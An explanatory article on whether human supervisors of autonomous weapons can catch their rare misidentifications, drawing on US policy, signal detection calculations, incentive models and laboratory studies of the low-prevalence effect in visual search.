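# Rare errors by reliable autonomous weapons, and whether human supervisors can catch them

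## Supervising a weapon that rarely errs

An autonomous weapon can, once someone has switched it on, choose a target and attack it without further human action. Armed forces have fielded weapons with such modes for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, and they often seat a supervisor at a console who can stop an attack before it happens. The supervisor may watch the weapon make hundreds of correct choices before it makes a wrong one, such as classifying an airliner as a bomber or a farm truck as a missile launcher. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it far more often when it is rare, as a reliable weapon's mistakes are.

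### Approving and vetoing

An engagement is one actual or proposed attack on one object. A person can supervise it in two ways. In the approve form, the weapon finds an object, classifies it as a valid target and holds fire until the supervisor consents. In the veto form, the console shows what the weapon is about to attack, and the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it within the time allowed. Specialists say the supervisor is "in the loop" in the approve form and "on the loop" in the veto form. The choice matters most when the supervisor does nothing, whether because of distraction, doubt or a broken radio link, since the weapon then holds fire under the approve form but attacks under the veto form.

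The same hardware can work with either form of supervision. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the US law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, meaning the drone can fly the whole mission while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each potential target, which is the approve form.

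The main US policy on these weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls the veto form an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". It defines this as an autonomous weapon designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The approve form falls mostly under a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find, identify and rank the candidates, so long as the operator decides which to engage. The semi-autonomous category also includes homing missiles that a person fires at a target found without the weapon's help, which fall outside the approve form because the operator has no machine choice to review.

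Neither form is required. The directive asks that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that no rule requires a human in the loop, though officials cite one. The definitions may also change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

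### Why states and campaigners look to the supervisor

Commanders can restrain a weapon without watching it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists control over the weapon's parameters (such as the types of object it may attack), control over the environment in which it operates, and control through human–machine interaction during use. The supervisor provides the last kind of control, for cases in which the others fail or events overtake the plan. For example, a weapon that may attack only armoured vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square can apply both limits and still fire on an ambulance if it classifies the ambulance as an armoured vehicle. Someone has to look at that particular engagement to stop it.

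Diplomats have put much weight on human supervision. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST article by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, reports that the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross have jointly called for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". The chair of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons wrote in April 2026 that compliance with international law needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One fear behind such statements is bias. The State of Palestine warned the group in 2023 that a system might treat all men of military age as combatants. Such an error would be common and a supervisor would soon learn to expect it, so it is a different problem from a rare error that follows no pattern. A minority of legal scholars see less need for a human supervisor.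 Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, whom Winter quotes, finds no rule of humanitarian law that necessarily forbids a degree of reliance on machines.

In the United States the worry extends to the country's own troops. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks that hastily rewriting the directive would pose to American and allied forces, and asked what would reduce those risks if the new version limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, drew attention to the directive's list of causes of failure, which includes human error and faulty human–machine interaction. Under the policy, the operator is therefore a possible source of failure as well as a remedy for it.

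ARI, a US advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and turns into rubber-stamping. Experiments can test this claim about human performance.

### The four outcomes of a review

A misidentification occurs when the weapon classifies a friendly, civilian or otherwise unlawful object as a valid target. Each engagement that reaches the supervisor has four possible outcomes, because the weapon either has or has not made a misidentification, and the supervisor either stops the attack or lets it go ahead. The counts below are invented and describe a supervisor who has reviewed 1,000 engagements.

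| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor lets it go ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon has misidentified the object | 6 (error caught) | 4 (error missed) | 10 |
| Weapon is correct | 20 (wrong veto) | 970 (correct engagement let through) | 990 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for, here 10 misidentifications in 1,000 cases, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of the weapon's misidentifications that the supervisor stops, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. A wrong veto stops a correct engagement. This supervisor made 20, about 2% of the 990 correct engagements. The table leaves out objects that the weapon wrongly ignored, because the weapon never proposed to attack them.

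A wrong veto can also lead to deaths, for example by letting a missile through to a ship. A supervisor who vetoed every engagement would catch every error, but the weapon would be useless. The directive allows for this trade-off. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it expressly rules out reading this as a duty never to engage.

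Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a supervisor catches rare errors. The supervisor in the table made the right decision in 976 of 1,000 engagements. Someone who approved every engagement without looking would have been right in 990 but would have caught none of the 10 errors.

Two further terms come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is how well an observer can tell errors from correct engagements, whatever the observer's bias. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer demands before judging an engagement to be an error. Suppose a second supervisor reviews the same 1,000 engagements, catches only 4 of the 10 errors, and makes only 5 wrong vetoes. By the usual formula, this supervisor has almost exactly the same sensitivity as the first but demands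 stronger evidence before intervening, and so misses more errors and wrongly stops fewer correct attacks.

A sharper camera or a second sensor can raise a supervisor's sensitivity, making it possible to catch more errors without more wrong vetoes. Ordering supervisors to be more suspicious mainly shifts their criterion, so they catch more errors but also issue more wrong vetoes.

### Better weapons, rarer errors

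An airport screener looks for knives, and the number of knives that passengers carry does not depend on how good the X-ray machine is. The supervisor of a weapon is in an odder position. The search target is the machine's mistake, so the quality of the machine fixes the prevalence. (The word "target" is awkward here. To the weapon it means the object under attack, and to a researcher on visual search it means whatever the observer is trying to find.)

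If a weapon misidentifies 1 object in 20, a supervisor who reviews 200 engagements will see about ten errors, enough to learn what they look like. If engineers improve the weapon until it errs once in 1,000 engagements, the same supervisor will see an average of one error in every five sets of 200, and most sets will contain none. Like any sensible policy, the directive requires rigorous testing to make failures improbable, but for operator-supervised weapons it also relies on a person to step in when a failure occurs. As the weapon becomes more reliable, that person gets less practice at recognizing failures and stepping in.

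The improved weapon is not necessarily more dangerous, because it makes far fewer errors. The number that get past the supervisor may well fall even if the supervisor catches a smaller share of them. But planners have less reason to count the supervisor as a second safeguard of known strength. If they measure the catch rate in trials where errors are common and apply it to a weapon that almost never errs, they will probably overestimate the protection the supervisor provides.

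The prevalence of errors also changes with the setting. ARI notes that machine learning systems do well on inputs that resemble their training data but can quickly get worse on inputs that do not, while still producing confident answers. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements over open desert might err once in 20 over a town, where a supervisor used to the desert would still expect errors to be rare.

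It is hard to say how many people are in this position today. Some older weapons can select and engage targets under defined conditions. ARI's examples include the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Patriot air-defence system. Drones are mostly at an earlier stage. According to the CSIS analysis, a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine involves three to six people, and nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest. The trend is towards fewer people per weapon. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". An operator watching a whole team would have more engagements to review and less time for each.

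Rarity is easy to confuse with two other causes of missed errors. The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the share of targets missed when targets become rare. That share rises several-fold in some laboratory searches, and even a rested observer can show the effect. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a watch goes on, and it can occur even if prevalence never changes. Over-trust in automation is a readiness to accept an answer because a machine gave it, and it can lead people to pass errors they would have noticed working alone. A tired supervisor of a weapon with a long record of success may be subject to all three at once, which makes it hard to say afterwards why that person missed a particular error.

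### How the task differs from a laboratory search

Much of the evidence on rare targets comes from volunteers who search pictures on a screen for a specified object. Supervising a weapon differs from this task in three ways, so the laboratory figures apply to it only to the extent that other evidence supports the comparison.

First, the machine has already given an answer. A volunteer starts with an unmarked picture and has to decide where to look and when to give up, while a supervisor starts with one marked object and a label such as "hostile". This could help because the supervisor doesn't have to search for the object, but it could also hurt, because the label suggests a conclusion before the supervisor has examined anything and the evidence against it may lie outside the marked area, such as in a school bus parked next to a marked truck. Laboratory searches without machine advice cannot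 show which effect is stronger.

The second difference is in what the supervisor can see. In a laboratory search the target is on the screen, and an observer who looks in the right place has a fair chance of recognising it. A weapon's supervisor has only the sensor picture. Puscas observes that when people control an uncrewed system from a distance, their whole sensory connection with it passes through the interface. The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were looking at symbols on a display. If a friendly aircraft and an enemy missile produce the same symbol, the supervisor's sensitivity for that error is close to zero, and taking more care will not raise it. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules do not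 remove the difficulty, because a weapon can misidentify the object in front of it while its status display shows no fault.

Third, volunteers in many search experiments decide for themselves when to stop looking, whereas the speed of the engagement limits how long a supervisor can look. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Legal writers disagree about how much time the law should secure. In a survey of their proposals that Winter cites, some ask only for the ability to cancel or suspend an attack, and others for "sufficient time for deliberation". ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. That minimum would not guarantee that anyone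 could spot a misidentification, and the proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems. The directive also waives its special senior review for operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they engage only materiel (equipment, not people). Supervisors have the least time to look in these engagements, and in the veto form the weapon fires if the supervisor is still looking when time runs out.

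## What calculation predicts for a supervisor of rare errors

Signal detection theory can predict, without an experiment, how many errors an ideal supervisor would catch. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight of AI in general, and the same mathematics applies to weapons. The ideal supervisor never tires, knows exactly how often the weapon errs and always picks the criterion that minimises expected harm. Real supervisors do worse, but the calculation separates the misses that need a psychological explanation from those that even an ideal supervisor would make.

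### The best criterion

Suppose a number represents how wrong each engagement seems to the supervisor. The numbers for correct engagements follow a bell curve around a low average, and those for errors follow an equally wide bell curve around a higher average. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that sensitivity (d′) in this model is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the supervisor can only guess. At d′ = 2 they overlap somewhat, and a supervisor who vetoes everything above the halfway point between the averages will veto 84% of errors and allow 84% of correct engagements.

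Halfway is seldom the best place for the cut-off. Take an impression that is L times as likely to come from an error as from a correct engagement. If errors make up a share p of all engagements, the odds that this engagement is an error are L × p/(1 − p). A veto does less expected harm than inaction when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a missed error, exceed the cost of a wrong veto. So L has to exceed a threshold, β:

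β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong veto / cost of a missed error)

This threshold determines the criterion c, which is the distance of the cut-off above the halfway point, and c determines how often the supervisor vetoes each kind of engagement:

c = ln β / d′

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

wrong-veto rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The costs can express values rather than sums of money. Douer and Meyer (2018) used them this way in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which applied the theory to supervisors of autonomous weapons. Attacking a civilian object, for example, could have a very high cost. In their model, a rational operator is more inclined to attack once a reliable weapon has classified an object as a target. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*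 (2023) reaches the same conclusion. In the formula above, p already accounts for the weapon's reliability, because it is the error rate among objects that the weapon has proposed to attack. A supervisor who lowers p further because the weapon is reliable counts the same evidence twice.

### One error per thousand engagements

Suppose a supervisor with a d′ of 2 reviews 100,000 engagements by a weapon that errs once in 1,000. The supervisor has to catch 100 errors without vetoing the 99,900 correct engagements. The best possible result depends heavily on how many times worse a missed error is than a wrong veto.

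| Cost ratio | Best criterion c | Errors caught, out of 100 | Correct engagements wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 44 | about 1,570 |
| 999 | 0 | 84 | about 15,850 |

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal supervisor catches fewer than one of the 100 errors on average. The odds are 999 to 1 against any given engagement being an error, and the supervisor's impression is hardly ever strong enough to outweigh them.

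This result follows from treating a missed error and a wrong veto as equally bad, even if the supervisor is never bored or careless. A commander can set that rule without meaning to, by rating supervisors on the share of their decisions that turn out right. Under that rule, the ideal supervisor makes only about 0.3 fewer mistakes per 100,000 engagements than someone who approves everything unseen. Missing 99 errors in 100 is then rational for the supervisor, even if the army would rather abort dozens of attacks than hit one bus. Scoring supervisors only on the errors they catch creates a different problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people checking AI-assisted work, warns that such a test "rewards suspicion".

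In the bottom row of the table, the supervisor has a high catch rate but also stops almost one correct attack in six, or 188 for every error caught. Whether an armed force can accept this depends on the mission. If the supervisor wrongly stops a drone from attacking a truck, the drone may get another chance an hour later, so a missed error might well be hundreds of times worse than a wrong veto. A ship's gun may get no second chance at an incoming missile, so a wrong veto there could be about as bad as a missed error, or even worse.

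Greater sensitivity eases the trade-off. At a cost ratio of 100, raising d′ from 2 to 3 increases the number of errors the ideal supervisor catches from 44 to 77 and reduces wrong vetoes to about 1,170.

By the same formulas, with d′ held at 2 and the cost ratio at 100, the ideal supervisor catches a smaller share of errors as the weapon becomes more reliable. When the weapon errs once in 20 engagements, the ideal supervisor catches 97% of errors but also stops 43% of correct attacks. At one error in 1,000 the best catch rate is 44%, and at one in 10,000 it is about 10%. The number of errors that escape still falls, from about 170 per 100,000 engagements to 56 and then to 9. People in laboratory searches also require stronger evidence before reporting a target as targets become rarer.

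### When a supervisor is better than none

Real supervisors do not choose the ideal criterion, so a practical test is whether their vetoes prevent more harm than they cause. Per engagement, the harm prevented is p × catch rate × cost of a missed error. The harm caused is (1 − p) × wrong-veto rate × cost of a wrong veto. Supervision beats no supervision when the first product is larger, which means that

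wrong-veto rate / catch rate < (p / (1 − p)) × (cost of a missed error / cost of a wrong veto)

If p = 0.001 and a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a wrong veto, the right-hand side is 0.1001. Supervision then reduces expected harm only if the wrong-veto rate is below about a tenth of the catch rate. For example, a supervisor who catches 60% of errors must stop fewer than about 6% of correct engagements.

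Under this limit, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 breaks even at a catch rate of about 70% and a wrong-veto rate of about 7%. At this ratio of harms, a supervisor with the same sensitivity who tries to catch more errors does more harm than good. The supervisor in the table's bottom row, who caught 84 errors, would be worse than no supervisor if a missed error were only 100 times as harmful as a wrong veto.

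A supervisor whose performance stays the same can also start doing more harm than good when the weapon improves. The invented supervisor in the previous section caught 60% of errors and wrongly stopped about 2% of correct engagements, a ratio of 0.034. That is well under the limit when the weapon makes one error in 1,000 engagements, but if it improves to one in 10,000, the limit drops to 0.01. In 100,000 engagements, this supervisor would then catch 6 of 10 errors, which would justify 600 wrong vetoes, but would make about 2,000.

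An ideal supervisor never fails this test, because it can always demand more evidence. But the gain does become small, and the inequality leaves out the supervisor's time and any delay while the weapon waits for an answer.

### The price of attention

The calculation so far assumes that checking takes the supervisor no effort. When it does take effort, a more reliable machine also gives people less reason to check. In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people reduced their effort when an AI presented a confident prediction. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI weakens the incentive to stay attentive, to the point that a high-performing algorithm may produce worse results from human and AI together than a weaker one.

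Costly attention changes the forecast for escaped errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of the time that AI saves, predicts that above a certain threshold the rate of escaped errors does not improve when the machine does, even among workers who judge its reliability correctly. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that s minutes of checking leave a fraction e^(−αs) of errors undetected, where α is the speed at which checking works. A sensible worker keeps checking until another minute would prevent only as much harm as a minute costs:

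α × p × e^(−αs) × (cost of a missed error) = cost of one minute

The product p × e^(−αs) is the share of all cases in which an error escapes. Nothing else in the equation changes when the machine improves, so this share stays the same. As long as any checking is worth the time, the worker cuts checking time by just enough to cancel the improvement.

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School examined what an employer would have to pay to prevent this. Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version of their result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). The employer can observe whether the final output is right, but not the supervisor's effort, and pays a bonus when the output is right. Suppose that properly checking one engagement takes $1 worth of the supervisor's effort and catches 80% of errors.

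A supervisor who does no checking still collects the bonus whenever the machine is right. Checking makes a difference only when the machine has erred and the supervisor notices, so it raises the chance of a bonus by 0.8 × p. To make the effort worthwhile, 0.8 × p × bonus must be at least $1, so the required bonus doubles each time the error rate halves. If the machine errs once in 20 engagements, the bonus has to be $25. If it errs once in 1,000, the bonus has to be $1,250, and the employer pays it for almost every engagement because the machine is almost always right.

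More elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues proved that the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero. This holds for any rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, rewards for overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers, though the lower bound they proved for these rules grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them, because the employer controls how often planted errors appear.

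An employer may decide not to pay such a bill. According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational organisation may delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An armed force that is formally required to have a supervisor could also keep the console staffed and tolerate inattention.

### Applying the contracting model to soldiers

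Soldiers earn a salary, with no bonus for each correct engagement. The model still applies to them in part, because it covers any reward that depends on outcomes, including one that comes from a soldier's own conscience.

Suppose a supervisor dreads causing a civilian's death and would spend effort worth $10,000 to avoid it. With the same figures as before, checking is worthwhile when 0.8 × p × $10,000 is at least $1, so the error rate p must be at least one in 8,000. A supervisor who is rational in this narrow sense checks a weapon that errs once in 1,000 but stops checking one that errs once in 10,000. The supervisor dreads the death just as much in the second case, but each check is less likely to prevent it.

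A duty to perform the check itself can motivate a supervisor regardless of the error rate. Armies punish a sentry for sleeping whether or not an enemy came, and a sentry may also stay awake out of pride in doing the job properly. The proof does not cover this case, because it concerns rewards based on accuracy alone, whereas an officer can observe some effort directly, such as whether the supervisor opened the second camera view, though not whether the supervisor thought about what it showed. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but this is advice to business leaders drawn from an economic model, so it is weak evidence about military discipline.

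Yin and colleagues also assume that pay never falls below zero, which rules out fines. Legal liability breaks that assumption. If a penalty for each missed error replaces the bonus, the penalty in the example must be $1,250 when the weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements. A diligent supervisor misses an error in one engagement in 5,000, and so expects to lose 25 cents per engagement. As the weapon becomes more reliable, the required penalty grows but the expected loss stays at 25 cents, so the cost of motivating the supervisor no longer rises steeply.

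The penalty still has to grow, to $1.25 million at one error in a million, and real punishments are limited. They are also uncertain. If investigators trace only one missed error in ten to the supervisor, the penalty has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. And a supervisor who is punished for missed errors but not for wrong vetoes can avoid all risk of punishment by stopping every attack.

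Liability may also fall on someone who had little power over the result. Douer and Meyer distinguish an operator's role responsibility, which is the duties assigned to them, from their causal responsibility, which is their actual influence on outcomes. They measure causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about whether the weapon attacks that remains once its own classification is known. A value of 0 means that the classification fully determines whether the weapon attacks, and 1 means that the outcome does not depend on the classification. They found that human causal responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions, yet they note that the law may still hold the operator fully responsible. Punishing such an operator for a missed error gives the next supervisor a reason to worry without making them better able to catch errors.

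### What the calculations leave out

The biggest omission is probably that some errors look right to both the machine and the human. The formulas give every error the same d′, but the objects a weapon misidentifies are those that resembled a target closely enough to fool its classifier, and they may well fool a supervisor who sees the same image. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming that the human and the machine observe uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature.

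Suppose instead that half of the 100 errors in the worked example look exactly like correct engagements. The supervisor will stop these errors only as often as correct engagements. With the same criterion as before, the number of errors caught falls from 44 to about 23 at a cost ratio of 100, and from 84 to 50 at a ratio of 999, while the number of wrong vetoes stays the same. To find out how common such errors are, testers must collect many of the weapon's real mistakes, which takes a long time because a reliable weapon rarely makes them.

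People also handle shared evidence badly. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research in which radiologists did not take into account that they and an AI were often looking at the same information. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests that a slightly weaker AI trained on independent information can sometimes make a better team. That is an argument for giving a weapon's supervisor a sensor that the classifier does not use.

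The formulas also hold skill fixed. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people gain skill by working through the machine's failures and lose it on cases they leave to the machine. Suppose working through one failure restores ten times the skill lost by leaving one case to the machine. To maintain their skill, people must then work two-thirds of all cases themselves if the machine fails in one case in 20, and 99% if it fails in one in 1,000. The difficulty disappears only if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. Without enough practice, the supervisor's d′ would fall as the weapon improved, and the best achievable catch rate would fall further than the formulas predict.

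The formulas also set no limit on how many engagements a person can review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewer's available time. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds per engagement can review 120 an hour. If a team of drones proposes 240 in that hour, half go unreviewed or all get less attention. Naito's argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit material and volume can keep growing. A commander can cap the number of weapons per supervisor, so only the basic constraint applies to weapons. Even so, if a weapon makes a tenth as many errors per attack but attacks ten times as often, it produces as many errors as before and leaves the supervisor less time to find each one.

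These calculations give the same result for the approve and veto forms. Douer and Meyer treat the two as differing only in whether the supervisor must act or can stay passive, and a perfectly rational supervisor finds both equally easy, unlike a distracted or hesitant one.

Finally, the calculation assumes, as Douer and Meyer state, that the ideal supervisor knows p and that p stays constant. The weapon described earlier errs once in 1,000 engagements over desert and once in 20 over a town. At a cost ratio of 100, a supervisor who keeps the criterion that was best for the desert would miss about 2,800 of the 5,000 errors in 100,000 engagements over the town, while one who knew about the change and adjusted would miss about 170.

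## Laboratory searches for rare targets

An ideal supervisor catches a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, and people searching pictures likewise find a smaller share of targets as targets become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Nature, 2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other everyday objects in crowded displays somewhat like airport X-ray images. They answered yes or no at their own pace and learned after each answer whether it was right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did.

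The rare tools were no harder to see than the common ones. The three researchers suggested that a long run of correct "no" answers leads people to end each search a little sooner, until they often stop before they would have found a tool.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) reported almost the same result from a similar task. Ten volunteers missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. False alarms, or reports of a tool in a display without one, fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. In signal detection theory, these figures give a sensitivity of about 3.7 in both cases and a criterion that rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. An ideal observer with that sensitivity would raise the criterion slightly more for the same change in prevalence, by about 1.0, whatever the penalties for a miss and a false alarm.

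So the volunteers did not overreact to rarity. But they were stricter than their instructions called for. Fleck and Mitroff had told them that it was imperative to miss no tools, yet at 2% prevalence they answered as if a false alarm were about three times as bad as a miss. (These figures are rough, because the formulas treat a whole display as a single impression.)

### Evidence from 62 comparisons

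*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target prevalence of 30% or less with one of about 50%. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how much people differ from one another. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (g = −1.80, because the researchers subtracted the rare condition from the common one). If people's criteria follow a bell curve, about 96% of those who search for rare targets are stricter than the average person who searches for common ones. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which chance could explain.

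The sensitivity result suggests that supervisors of autonomous weapons can tell errors from correct engagements as well when errors are rare as when they are common, but are less willing to call them errors.

The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. The estimate of 1.80 is probably too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a pattern that can arise when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the original papers did not report enough data. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a shift anywhere between 0.1 and 3.5.

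Most of the comparisons used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, but a reliable weapon might err only once in 1,000 engagements (0.1%). Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that rate held at lower prevalences, going from 2% to 0.1% would add only about 0.1 to the shift, and the laboratory results would apply almost unchanged to very reliable weapons.

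Signal detection theory predicts a different result, because the ideal criterion depends on the odds. The odds against an error are 49 to 1 at 2% prevalence and 999 to 1 at 0.1%. For an observer with a d′ of 2, the ideal criterion rises by 1.9 as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, and by another 1.5 as it falls from 2% to 0.1%.

An experiment with road videos roughly tests the two predictions. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024; Benjamin Wolfe, not the Jeremy Wolfe of the 2005 experiment) reanalysed data from volunteers, all licensed drivers, who watched a third of a second of dashboard video and judged whether it showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Other drivers had rated how dangerous each clip looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and Wolfe calculated the danger rating at which the volunteers called a clip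 a hazard half the time. This threshold was 0.30 higher when 4% of the clips contained a hazard than when 50% did. In a separate group, it was 0.32 higher at 1% than at 10%.

The odds fit the data much better than percentage points, which predict that the shift between 10% and 1% should be about a fifth of the shift between 50% and 4%. Each volunteer saw only about six hazards in the 1% session, so this result isn't conclusive on its own, but it is consistent with results from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

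Other things being equal, the supervisor of a weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements will therefore probably miss a larger share of errors than volunteers miss when targets appear in 2% to 5% of displays. Testing this directly would be laborious, because showing one person 20 errors at that rate would require 20,000 displays, which would take about 19 hours at the pace of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers.

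### Demanding more evidence and quitting sooner

A stricter criterion describes the pattern of people's answers, but several mental processes could produce that pattern. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed a dual-threshold model in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. In this model, a searcher inspects one object after another and applies a criterion to each. The searcher also has a quitting threshold, which determines how long they search before answering "nothing there". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence from each object and also quit sooner.

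Another possible explanation was that people who give the same answer repeatedly may start to give it faster, and make more mistakes for that reason alone. To test this, Wolfe and Van Wert ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as they would if people had relaxed their criterion for answering "yes", but the volunteers did not give their frequent "yes" answers any faster.

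The two researchers also varied prevalence gradually over a long series of displays. The criterion and the time people took to answer "no" changed with prevalence, while sensitivity and the time they took to answer "yes" did not. A single overall criterion can't explain this, because something must also determine when people stop searching.

Eye-tracking gives an idea of how much each threshold contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Peltier and Becker in which 10% of displays contained a target. In 76% of the misses, the volunteer never looked directly at the target, and in the rest they looked at it and rejected it.

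This suggests that search experiments overstate the problem for some weapons. Suppose the console marks the object under attack and the evidence of the error is in that object, such as a tractor's wheels on a supposed tank. Most of the misses in Peltier and Becker's experiment would then have no equivalent at the console, and only the stricter criterion would still apply. If the evidence lies outside the marked area, the supervisor may still stop searching too soon.

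### The habitual "no"

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the volunteers who missed a rare tool had seen it but, after hundreds of "no" answers, pressed the "no" key out of habit before they could stop themselves. They gave ten more volunteers an extra key that reversed their answer to the previous display.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, correction key, first answers | Tools missed, correction key, after corrections |
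|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, the volunteers with the extra key missed about as many tools as the others, but they corrected most of their misses of the rarest tools. Of all their corrections, 94% turned a miss into a hit. Response times were consistent with this. Volunteers without the key answered faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit, and they slowed down right after a miss even though nobody had told them about it.

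Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct their responses. That conclusion was too strong, because the study compared two groups of only ten people, and each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

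Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a paper whose title gives its result: *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Wolfe's group had also tried penalising volunteers for answering too fast, but they still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that the penalties gave volunteers a second task, keeping track of time, and that some may have waited before searching instead of searching for longer.

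The road videos help to explain the disagreement. Rarity raised the overall threshold by 0.28 among drivers who could correct their answers, almost as much as the 0.30 among those who could not. But for the most dangerous quarter of hazards, rarity raised the miss rate by 6 percentage points with corrections and 12 without. For the least dangerous quarter, it raised the miss rate by more than 30 points in both groups. People can take back a hasty answer about something obvious, such as a hammer among birds or a car about to hit them, but they have no reason to correct an answer they still believe.

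A weapon's errors are likely to be the less obvious kind, since a classifier has already got them wrong. Corrections would also need time. A supervisor who approves an attack and realises the mistake half a second later can undo it only if the weapon can break off. The veto form has no "no" key, so this kind of habit can't explain the misses there.

### Wandering minds

People's minds wander during long, boring stretches without a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tried to measure how much of the low-prevalence effect this explains. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched online 1,420 times for a T of a particular colour among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked participants whether they had just been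 thinking about the search or something else.

People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the increase was larger in the 10% group. When the researchers compared statistical models of the misses, one method favored a model that included only mind wandering over the models that also included prevalence, by a factor of at least eight. By another method, the difference between these models was smaller than its margin of error.

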